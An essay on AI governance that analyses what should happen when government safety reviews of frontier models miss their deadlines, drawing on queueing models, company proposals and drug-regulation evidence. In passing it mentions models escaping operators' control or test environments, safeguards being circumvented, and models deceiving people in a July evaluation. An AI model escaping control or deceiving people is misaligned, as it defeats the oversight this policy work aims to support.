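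If the law forbids release without a finished review, the developer can launch on 20 April at the earliest. The time limit is then only a target for the reviewers, and the developer has to wait until they finish, even if that takes until August.

If permission is automatic, the developer can launch on 31 March. The reviewers may continue, but by the time they finish, the public will have had the model for almost three weeks.

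A time-limited extension gives the reviewers a fixed amount of extra time, say 30 days. In this case they finish within it, and the model again launches on 20 April. If they were still working on 30 April, one of the other defaults would have to apply, so an extension only postpones the choice between them.

Conditional release lets the developer launch on 31 March under restrictions that last until the review is finished. For example, the developer might offer the model only to trusted partners and agree to withdraw it if the reviewers find a serious problem.

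Lawmakers also have to decide what pauses the review deadline. If time keeps running while reviewers wait for an answer from the developer, automatic permission rewards developers who answer slowly. A review that nobody has started also differs from one in which reviewers found something alarming and want more time to understand it, because the alarming result is evidence that the model is dangerous.

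The default when time runs out determines whether a shortage of reviewers causes delays or unreviewed releases. The table uses the standard queueing model again, with one-week reviews done in order of arrival. If permission to release is automatic once the time limit passes, the team abandons the unfinished review.

| Utilisation | No release without a review: mean time to a result | Automatic permission after 30 days: share released without a finished review | Automatic permission after 60 days: share released without a finished review |
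| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 weeks | 6% | 1% |
| 80% | 5 weeks | 13% | 4% |
| 90% | 10 weeks | 16% | 7% |
| 150% | grows without limit | 36% | 34% |

If L is the time limit, S the mean review time and ρ the utilisation, the share released without a finished review is

(1 − ρ)E / (1 − ρE), where E = e^(−(1 − ρ)L/S)

At 80% utilisation, doubling the limit from 30 to 60 days cuts the share of models not reviewed in time from about one in eight to one in 24. At 150%, more work comes in than the team can do, so applications spend the extra time waiting and doubling the limit makes hardly any difference. An extension can help a team get through a busy month, but not if the team is too small for its usual workload.

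### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes automatically allowing a developer to deploy a model without penalty if the US testing centre doesn't finish evaluating it in time "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". The evaluation would be compulsory before the public release of the most capable models, once the centre had enough expertise and capacity. Congress would set the time limit, and OpenAI doesn't suggest one.

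A fixed limit makes the process predictable, since a developer can announce a launch date without knowing how many rivals are ahead of it in the queue. OpenAI also wants to protect "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing small improvements often and learning from how people use them. If each release could be delayed indefinitely, developers would have a reason to save up their changes for a few large releases, which are harder to review. OpenAI also doesn't want one institution to be the sole gatekeeper. Developers could still share models with outside evaluators before or during the government's review, so outsiders may have examined a model even if the government misses its deadline.

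OpenAI would not let the centre block a release even after a finished review, so less is lost under the clause than it might seem. The centre would recommend fixes, and the developer would decide whether to launch and would have to publish the findings and its response. If the review misses the deadline, the public loses those findings and the chance that the developer would have acted on them before launch.

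OpenAI also proposes in the blueprint that federal agencies allow frontier systems on their own computers only after a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that launched a system because the centre ran out of time to review it could not sell it to those agencies until a recognised evaluator had examined it. That gives the developer some reason to wait, though a weak one if most of its customers are private.

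Khan (2026) objects that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The table supports this objection, since the share of models released without a finished review rises from 6% to 36% as the team goes from half-busy to overloaded. The share would rise further if launches were bunched together. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could hand over its model in the same week as everyone else, and a government that wanted fewer reviews could cut the centre's budget without changing the law.

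OpenAI partly anticipates this by delaying the duty until the centre is ready. But the blueprint has no provision for a fall in capacity like the one in 2026, when the centre lost staff and two directors. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and again pointed to the blueprint as the way to achieve it.

Khan also objects that OpenAI relies on public disclosure and liability for severe harm to discipline developers, and neither can undo the most extreme harms, such as a biological attack or a loss of control. Khan would either fund the centre well enough to meet its deadlines or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension, however, helps only if the centre can keep up with its reviews on average. Khan grants that it is legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

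### Anthropic's framework and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, treats a lack of time very differently. It would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly. A government agency could act on any of four violations, one of which is that the evaluator lacked the time or access to do a thorough job. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could also seek to restrict access to models already in use.

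If a review is not finished in time, the developer benefits under OpenAI's clause but is at fault under Anthropic's rule. Anthropic's rule would therefore lead the developer to hand over its material early, answer questions promptly and choose an evaluator with time to spare.

The two proposals are less directly opposed than this suggests, for three reasons. First, Anthropic offers the rule as one of several possible approaches and suggests that governments could begin with something lighter. Second, the evaluator examines the developer's risk report, which is due at least every six months, so its work isn't tied to a launch date, and a ban would fall on the developer's next models. Third, and most importantly, the developer chooses the evaluator and can hire another if the first is too busy. When the only reviewer is a government office with a queue, the developer has no alternative, and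 a ban would punish it for a staff shortage it could not control.

Anthropic's rule does carry over to delays that the developer causes. If the developer supplies a broken version of the model or refuses access to a version without safeguards, the review deadline should be paused, and the developer should not gain permission to release the model.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, also calls for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. OpenAI would leave the deployment decision to the developer. Both companies have a stake in the rule Congress chooses because they would have to wait for reviews under it.

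The House bills closest to these proposals mostly do not specify what happens when a review is unfinished. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, examines the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June, and the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. According to Sexton, neither would require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. FRONTIER's time limit applies to reporting risks. A private verifier that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. If the verifier has not finished by launch day, this procedure does not delay the release. In practice, this is close to automatic permission, with a power to intervene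 later.

Under a law that requires approval before release, such as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a late review keeps the model off the market unless Congress writes in an exception.

### Deadlines in drug reviews

The best evidence of how deadlines affect reviewers comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the FDA accepted time limits. It had to review nine in ten drugs on time, within six months for those with priority status and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. If it missed this target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Drugs were not approved automatically when the FDA missed a deadline, so studies of the FDA test the effect of deadline pressure on reviewers but not the effect of automatic approval.

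The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues studied this system and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems once on the market than drugs it had approved at other times.

The FDA disputed the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter, in a letter to the journal, acknowledged mistakes but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusions still held. In the revised data, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few between groups could change the result noticeably.

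Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, with a longer period and more measures of harm. They first checked whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, so it is unlikely that approvals bunched there for some unrelated reason.

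They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, counting a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the two months before its deadline. Near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of other drugs had been withdrawn, for example, about 12% of near-deadline drugs would have been. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued some dosage forms of these drugs more often too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

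An alternative explanation is that dangerous drugs are harder to review and therefore reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Their comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer to review. These steps make the alternative less likely but cannot rule it out, because nobody assigned deadlines to drugs at random. The study shares most of its drugs with the one from 2008, so it is not an independent replication. Because it covers only approved drugs, it cannot show how many good ones the FDA sent back to their makers to meet a deadline.

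Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, that the damage occurred late in the review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. An AI review has a similar last stage, when evaluators work out what the test results mean, agree on fixes with the developer and check that the fixes work. A team facing a hard deadline could finish every test on time and still skimp on this stage.

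Removing the legal deadline wouldn't remove the pressure to finish reviews by a certain date. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no rule requires it. Approvals made in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially for the drugs that regulators rushed the most. People reviewing AI models would probably feel similar pressure if they knew the planned launch date.

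The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a research brief based on the same work, outlines two remedies. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. A second review would be useful after a month like September 2026, when ten models came out. But it takes reviewers' time just when they have a backlog, so regulators would have to limit it to the riskiest models.

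Carpenter and colleagues note that the benefits of faster decisions could still outweigh the harm from deadlines. A count of withdrawals does not include the patients who got an effective drug sooner.

### Two laws that abandoned automatic permission

American drug law once had the kind of default that OpenAI proposes. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, Congress passed a law in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, but the law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. If the FDA did nothing in that time, the company could sell the drug.

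In 1960 the American distributor of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, applied to the FDA to sell it. By default, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA acted. It stayed off the market only because the FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before anyone could sell it.

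The law on new chemicals changed in the same direction much later. The Toxic Substances Control Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to review a new chemical, and the agency can extend this by up to 90 more. Until 2016, a company could start production when the period ended, unless the EPA had acted to stop it. Since then, the EPA has had to make a finding on the chemical's risk before production can start. If the EPA misses the deadline through no fault of the company, it refunds the company's fee and still has to make the finding.

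The refund has not kept reviews on time. In May 2025 the EPA put its backlog at more than 500 new chemicals whose reviews had run past the legal time limit. Requiring a finished review protects the public when an agency is understaffed, but the delays hurt applicants rather than the government, which therefore has little reason to hire more staff.

The EPA handles hundreds of chemicals a year, while an AI testing centre would have only a few dozen models to review, so it could keep up more easily if it had the staff. But a three-month delay matters more to an AI developer than to a chemical company, because the developer's best model may be out of date by the end of it, and a fee refund would make up for very little of that loss.

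### Defaults for reversible and irreversible releases

The right default depends largely on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. If customers use it on the developer's own servers, the developer can add filters or cut off access within hours. Sexton recounts, for example, that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way round its safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a government order could not recover them all.

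Withdrawing a model stops further use but doesn't reverse what has already happened. If a hosted model has explained how to make a pathogen more transmissible, the user still has the explanation after the model is withdrawn. A release is therefore reversible only if the model is unlikely to cause irreversible harm in the time it takes to notice a problem and shut the model off.

For a hosted model that passes this test, conditional release is the best default. The developer could give the model to trusted partners at the deadline while the reviewers continued their work. Under the American timetable, a review that ran two weeks late could finish during the partner stage without delaying the public launch. Minor variants of an already reviewed model could go straight to the public at the deadline, which would avoid delaying the frequent small releases that OpenAI is worried about.

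Conditional release only works if someone finishes the review. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* provides a rough parallel. It covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020, provided that their makers confirmed the benefit later. Of these, 33 received full approval, 11 left the market and 8 still had provisional status. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of the 52, usually a new warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether early approval made the drugs more dangerous. But if problems with AI models took as long to emerge, developers would have replaced most of the models by then. The restrictions on a conditionally released model should therefore stay in place until the reviewers finish, and the reviewers should have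 a second, fixed deadline.

Open-weight releases should wait for a finished review, and so should any model whose early tests suggest that it could give serious help with a biological or chemical attack or escape its operators' control. If the reviewers have found something alarming, they should be able to extend the review for a fixed period, with written reasons, and a more senior official should have to approve any further extension. If they haven't started, the government is at fault, and the developer needs some protection against an indefinite delay. Moving an application to the front of the queue after a maximum wait would provide this without releasing the model unreviewed. It would only work if reviewers could keep up with applications on average, since otherwise every application would eventually be overdue and moving to the front would no longer shorten the wait.

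The default also affects which model reviewers should examine first, because a model about to be released unreviewed is more urgent than an equally dangerous one that cannot be released until they have reviewed it.

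## Harm to others from delay and from release

A late review and an unsafe release can both hurt people who neither built the model nor asked for it. If a useful model is delayed, they go without its benefits in the meantime. After an unsafe release, somebody may use the model to attack them, or it may cause accidental damage.

Losses from delay build up each week until the model is released. They are usually much smaller than the model's full value, because people go on using older models. If last year's model does nine-tenths of the same job, each week of delay loses users only a tenth of the new model's weekly value. An unsafe release usually carries a small chance of a very large loss. That chance depends on what is wrong with the model and hardly at all on how long its developer waited. The figures below leave out the sales the developer loses during the wait, because that loss is its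 own.

Officials therefore need to estimate separately, for each application, how much a week's delay would harm outsiders and how much harm a review would prevent, since one can be high when the other is low.

### Whether to review the most dangerous model first

A team that can examine only one model should choose the most dangerous one only if four conditions hold. People would get to use that model even without a review, the review would make it safer, delaying other models does less harm than the review prevents, and reviewers can tell which model is most dangerous before they examine it.

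Suppose two models each need four weeks of review. Model X has a 2% chance of a flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm to other people, and its release would benefit them by 1 unit a week. Model Y has a 0.1% chance of an equally harmful flaw, and its release would benefit them by 5 units a week. A review catches 70% of flaws, which the developer then fixes. Reviewing X therefore cuts its expected harm by 14 units, from 20 to 6. Reviewing Y cuts its expected harm by 0.7 units, from 1 to 0.3.

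The table compares the two review orders under two rules. Under the strict rule, neither model can be released until its review is finished. Under the lenient rule, both are released after four weeks, which gives the team time to review only one.

| Rule and order | Loss from delay | Expected harm from flaws | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, Y first | 28 | 6.3 | 34.3 |
| Strict, X first | 44 | 6.3 | 50.3 |
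| Lenient, Y first | 24 | 20.3 | 44.3 |
| Lenient, X first | 24 | 7.0 | 31.0 |

Under the strict rule, the team should review Y first, although X is twenty times as likely to have the flaw. The team will examine X before anyone outside can use it, so the expected harm from flaws is the same in either order. The order changes only the harm from delay, and delaying Y by a week does five times as much harm as delaying X by a week. Under the lenient rule, both models come out on the same day whatever the team does, so the order affects only how much harm the review prevents, and the team should review X first.

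Real systems often fall between these rules. American reviews are voluntary, so a developer may not wait. Suppose the model placed second might be released unreviewed after four weeks, and otherwise waits for its review. The two orders are then equally good if the chance of unreviewed release is about 55%, and X should go first if the chance is higher.

This gives developers an incentive to threaten release before review. Suppose that X's developer will release after four weeks whether or not the review is finished, while Y's developer will wait as long as it takes. With the numbers above, Y should still go first, because that order gives 44.3 units of harm rather than 50.3. But if X's chance of a flaw were 3% instead of 2%, putting X first would be slightly better, and a government that chose the less harmful order would reward the less cooperative developer for its threat. A default that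 binds every developer equally removes the threat, which is a good reason to settle the default before deciding priority.

A review also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's blueprint leaves the decision to launch with the developer. If developers under such an arrangement fix only half of what reviewers find, reviewing X prevents 7 units of harm instead of 14. A team that keeps finding the same flaw in one company's models, and sees the company launch them anyway, may do more good by reviewing another company's models.

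The team should also account for review time by prioritising the reviews that prevent the most harm per week of work. Suppose X and four less dangerous models will all be released in four weeks. Each of the four has a 0.8% chance of the same flaw and needs only a week of review. Reviewing the four would prevent 22.4 units of harm and reviewing X would prevent 14, so the team should review the four instead of X, even though X is the most dangerous.

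The lowest total in the table comes from releasing Y without a review, which adds 0.7 units of expected harm but lets X out four weeks earlier than the best order under the strict rule. Releasing Y on the first day would bring the total down to 11. A government could reasonably still insist on reviewing Y if it did not believe the 0.1% figure. Insisting on the grounds that every frontier model is dangerous by definition would not be sensible, because on these numbers a four-week delay to Y causes nearly thirty times as much harm as the review prevents.

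### Internal use, open weights and rival models

A model awaiting review can still do harm if the developer's own staff are using it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that AI performs a growing share of Anthropic's research, and that companies are racing to automate research fully even though they recognise the risk of losing control of their models. An unreleased model can also be stolen. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American developers.

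For internal use to put X ahead of Y under the strict rule, each week of it would need to carry almost a 0.6% chance of the 1,000-unit loss, assuming that a review removes 70% of that risk too. Over a four-week wait, this comes to more than the whole risk of releasing X to the public. If officials believed that using a model internally was that dangerous, they should restrict its use on the day it arrives rather than wait four weeks for a reviewer. The American framework reportedly does restrict employees' access during the 30 days. A review does even less against theft, because a thief takes the weights and leaves behind the filters that run on the developer's servers, so the remedy is better security, whatever the order of the queue.

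Nobody can recall open weights once they are released. This is a strong reason to hold the release until a review is finished, but a weaker reason to review the model before others. If the developer cannot release the model until the review is finished, an open-weight model does no more harm while it waits than any other model, and its place in the queue should depend on what people lose by not having it.

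That changes when the developer is free to publish, as American developers are under a framework that doesn't cover open weights. Suppose the operator of a hosted model would notice an attack and cut off access after a quarter of the damage. A flaw in the hosted version of X then does 250 units of damage, and a review prevents 3.5. No one can cut off access to the open version, so a review prevents the full 14. If two models launch on the same day and only one team is free, the team should examine the open model, if the developer will let it. It should concentrate on what the model can do, because users can train the refusals out of a model they have downloaded.

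If a rival model with similar abilities is already on the market, releasing X adds less danger and delaying it does less harm. Suppose the rival already gives attackers, and everyone else, 80% of what X would. X then adds 4 units of expected harm instead of 20, a review prevents 2.8 of those units, and a week's delay causes 0.2. Under the lenient rule, X would still be reviewed before Y, but the case for doing so is much weaker.

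This reasoning holds for misuse but much less for loss of control. An attacker with one good hacking tool gains little from a second. But if two models each tend to break out of their test environment, the second adds as much danger as it would alone. The existing model may also be withdrawn. The Center for AI Safety recounts that a government order made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. If a reviewer had approved a similar model with little scrutiny on 11 June because Fable 5 was already out, that justification would no longer have held the next day.

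Forecasts of rival models deserve even less weight than rival models that already exist. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (early June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That may well be right, but any developer can claim that somebody else is about to release the same thing. If a government accepted this claim as grounds for a lighter or later review, every applicant would make it.

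### Cyber defence and limited access during review

A model that is good at finding software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Under a strict rule, reviewers might assess it early because defenders need it, but not because it is dangerous.

Call such a model Z, and suppose that its general release would be worth 10 units a week to other people. Under the strict rule, with four-week reviews, Z should be reviewed before Y, and the two models' delays together lose 80 units. Now suppose that trusted partners can use Z from the first day, and that this secures 6 of the 10 units. Delaying Z's general release then loses only 4 units a week, less than the 5 lost by delaying Y, so Y should be reviewed first. The total loss falls by 28 units, to 52. Early access is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 28 units of expected harm, which is equivalent to a 2.8% chance of a 1,000-unit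 attack.

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence on how much of the benefit partners can secure. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began giving only selected organisations access, through Project Glasswing, because it feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely (Nolan, 2026). The programme's home page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic was waiting for stronger safeguards rather than a government review, but the case still shows what limited access can do during a delay.

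Partners that could repair their own software had impressive early results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

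Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

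Anthropic said in May that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosing it, and that it expected many more patches soon. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was withholding details and asking for trust.

Six months later, the evidence seemed to support his complaint more than Anthropic's expectation. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 (about 0.6%) had led to a known fix. That percentage is a little unfair, since Anthropic had not yet checked most of the findings. But even among the roughly 5,100 validated flaws that had reached maintainers,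 only about 4% had a fix. The maintainer of cURL, a tool that much other software relies on to transfer data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 described no vulnerability.

The dashboard covers Anthropic's open-source scans and leaves out much of what partners did with their own code. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the 217 the dashboard shows. The figures suggest that limited access mainly benefited organisations with staff to write and install patches, not that it failed. The others lacked people to make repairs, and an earlier general release would have given them more reports to read. An official who used the number of flaws a cyber model finds to estimate the harm from delaying it would badly overestimate that harm.

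Partners can also pass on part of the benefit. Confidentiality terms at first limited what they could publish, but Anthropic changed the terms in May so that partners could share findings with other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. The roughly 200 partners are a tiny fraction of these, though many of the others use their software.

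A few users in a private chat group reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite its limited release. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was hosted. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Each added partner therefore increases the risk of a leak, while the defensive benefit of adding one falls once the organisations with the most important software have access.

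Whoever chooses the partners has considerable power. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies got the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. If early access is meant to reduce harm during a review, it should go to those who run software that many others rely on and can fix it quickly.

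### What faster drug reviews gained and lost

Drug regulation is one of the few fields in which researchers have tried to measure the harms from delay and from release on the same scale. A 1992 law on fees and deadlines sped up the FDA's reviews, but Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems in drugs approved close to a deadline. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) examined whether the benefits of faster reviews outweighed the harms.

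They used drug sales and review times to estimate the value of earlier access. Consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion and drug makers $7 billion to $11 billion. The combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, which they estimated at no more than about 56,000 life-years. They called that an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson and Sun give a similar comparison in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

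The figure of 140,000 life-years is a sum of money divided by $100,000, not a count of years of life among patients. The sum includes the drug makers' profits, which should be excluded when the question is harm to others. At the same rate, the consumers' gain alone is worth 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. That is still more than 56,000, but the margin is small at the low end.

The estimate of harm has a more serious weakness, because it relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported there. For the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, the reports included 1,349 deaths. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues compared patients of a large Californian health insurer who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers. In *The Lancet* in 2005, they estimated that the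 drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44% of those were fatal, the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 627,000 life-years. That is eleven times their "extreme" bound for all withdrawn drugs combined and twice their highest estimate of the gain.

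This does not prove that faster reviews did more harm than good. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model full of assumptions, and nobody knows whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx after a longer review. But one drug can determine whether the policy as a whole appears beneficial or harmful, and how that drug counted depended on which data the researchers chose. One mistake with a very widely used product could cancel the gains from dozens of correct decisions. This risk is at least as great for frontier models, because hundreds of millions of people may use them within weeks.

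AI models differ from drugs in who bears the harm. A patient who takes a new drug gets both its benefit and its risk, but someone whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack may never have used the model used to write the attack. Adding up gains and losses hides this difference, so officials should be less willing to accept risks to outsiders for users' convenience than they would be if they assessed models the way they assess drugs.

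### Why the figures for AI models are weaker

Researchers studying drugs had sales figures, approval dates, withdrawals and the medical records of people who had and had not taken the product. There is no good equivalent of these data for AI models. Nobody has a comparison group of similar people who did not use the model, and attackers do not report which model helped them. The harms that worry reviewers most cannot be counted because they have not happened yet.

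A record of releases without serious harm is weak evidence about the risk of rare harms. If every release carried a 2% chance of a catastrophe, 50 releases would still pass without one more than a third of the time. Ruling out a 2% chance with 95% confidence would take about 150 releases without a catastrophe, and ruling out a 0.1% chance would take about 3,000. These figures hold only if the models are alike, but each new model can do things that the last could not.

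*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In its illustrative example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million. Confirming from experience that a risk is below this threshold would take some 30 million years of use by comparable models, so the developer would have to argue for it from the model's limits and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to make that argument reliably for systems with much more dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, after researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said that probably no developer could make a model fully robust to such attacks.

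Outsiders also have less information now that the American testing centre no longer publishes its evaluations. The Center for AI Safety relays reports that officials told the testing centre in June to stop. Estimates will probably be less accurate if no one outside government can check them.

Officials can sometimes choose the right order even with poor estimates. Under the strict rule, the estimate of X's danger made no difference. Under the lenient rule, X would have gone first at any chance of a flaw above 0.1%, so officials needed to know only that X was more dangerous than Y. The exact figure matters when it is uncertain whether the model left until second will be released unreviewed. If the chance of that is 80%, X should go first only if its chance of a flaw is above about 0.7%. Officials who can only place X's chance of a flaw between 0.1% and 2% then cannot tell which model to review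 first.

### What a short preliminary test adds

Before reviewing a model, reviewers can get a rough idea of how dangerous it is from a day of automated tests. The tests might consist of a fixed set of chemistry questions and a few standard hacking exercises.

Suppose that one new model in ten is like X, with a 2% chance of the flaw, that the rest are like Y, with a 0.1% chance, and that nobody can tell which is which from the outside. An untested model then has an average chance of 0.29%. The one-day test flags 80% of the models like X and, by mistake, 10% of those like Y. The chance of the flaw is then about 1% for a flagged model and about 0.15% for an unflagged one. If every model will come out at the deadline, reviewing a flagged one prevents 7 units of harm on average, compared with 2 for a model picked at random. In the uncertain case above, where the threshold is 0.7%, a model whose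 release is worth 1 unit a week would wait behind Y if untested but move to the front if flagged.

More than half of the flagged models in this example are false alarms, so a flag justifies an earlier review but no harsher measure. The test also misses one in five dangerous models, so an unflagged model may still be dangerous. A day of set questions is also unlikely to reveal behaviour like that which UK AISI encountered in July, when models began deceiving real people. Reviewers can therefore use a short test to decide which models to examine first, but a good result should not count as a finished review.

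## What makes an application urgent

A day of automated tests can give reviewers a rough idea of how dangerous a model is, but not of who would suffer if its review were delayed. Reviewers depend mostly on the developer for that information, and almost every developer wants its model reviewed first. Reviewers therefore need a written threshold that an application must meet before they expedite it.

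### Urgency, importance, severity and impatience

An application is urgent if the loss to other people grows quickly while it waits. Suppose attackers are breaking into ten hospitals a week through a software flaw, and a new model can write a repair that older models can't. For each week the model waits for review, the attackers break into ten more hospitals.

Importance is the total value at stake. A model that could transcribe a country's handwritten archives might be worth a great deal to historians, but it isn't urgent, because the archives and nearly all of that value will still be there next month.

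Severity is how badly each victim would suffer. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent poses a severe danger, but if nobody outside the developer can use it until the review is finished, waiting does not increase the danger to the public.

An applicant's impatience to be reviewed first does not make its application urgent. For example, a developer that has hired a conference hall for its launch may lose the deposit if the review runs late, but only the developer bears that loss.

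Any useful model is slightly urgent, because its future users lose a few weeks of use while it awaits review. Officials can take that loss into account when ordering the regular queue, but a fast lane makes sense only for applications where delay would cause a much larger loss.

### How other agencies decide what is urgent

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Since a 1996 amendment, a requester can go ahead of others by showing a "compelling need". This can be an "imminent threat to the life or physical safety of an individual". Journalists and others whose main work is spreading information can instead show an "urgency to inform the public" about government activity. Agencies may add grounds in their own rules.

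The requester certifies the facts in writing, and the agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite the request. *Expedited Processing*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that if the agency agrees, it must answer "as soon as practicable", with no fixed date. CSOSA (2026), the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, processes expedited requests in a separate track, in order of arrival.

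Agencies decided 77,737 requests for expedited processing in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). That is nearly double the 40,268 reported for 2022 in the department's *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2023*. These government-wide totals don't include a grant rate, but the Department of Justice (2024) has published grants and refusals for its own offices. In fiscal year 2023, 22 of them granted 487 requests and refused 4,993, a grant rate of about 9%.

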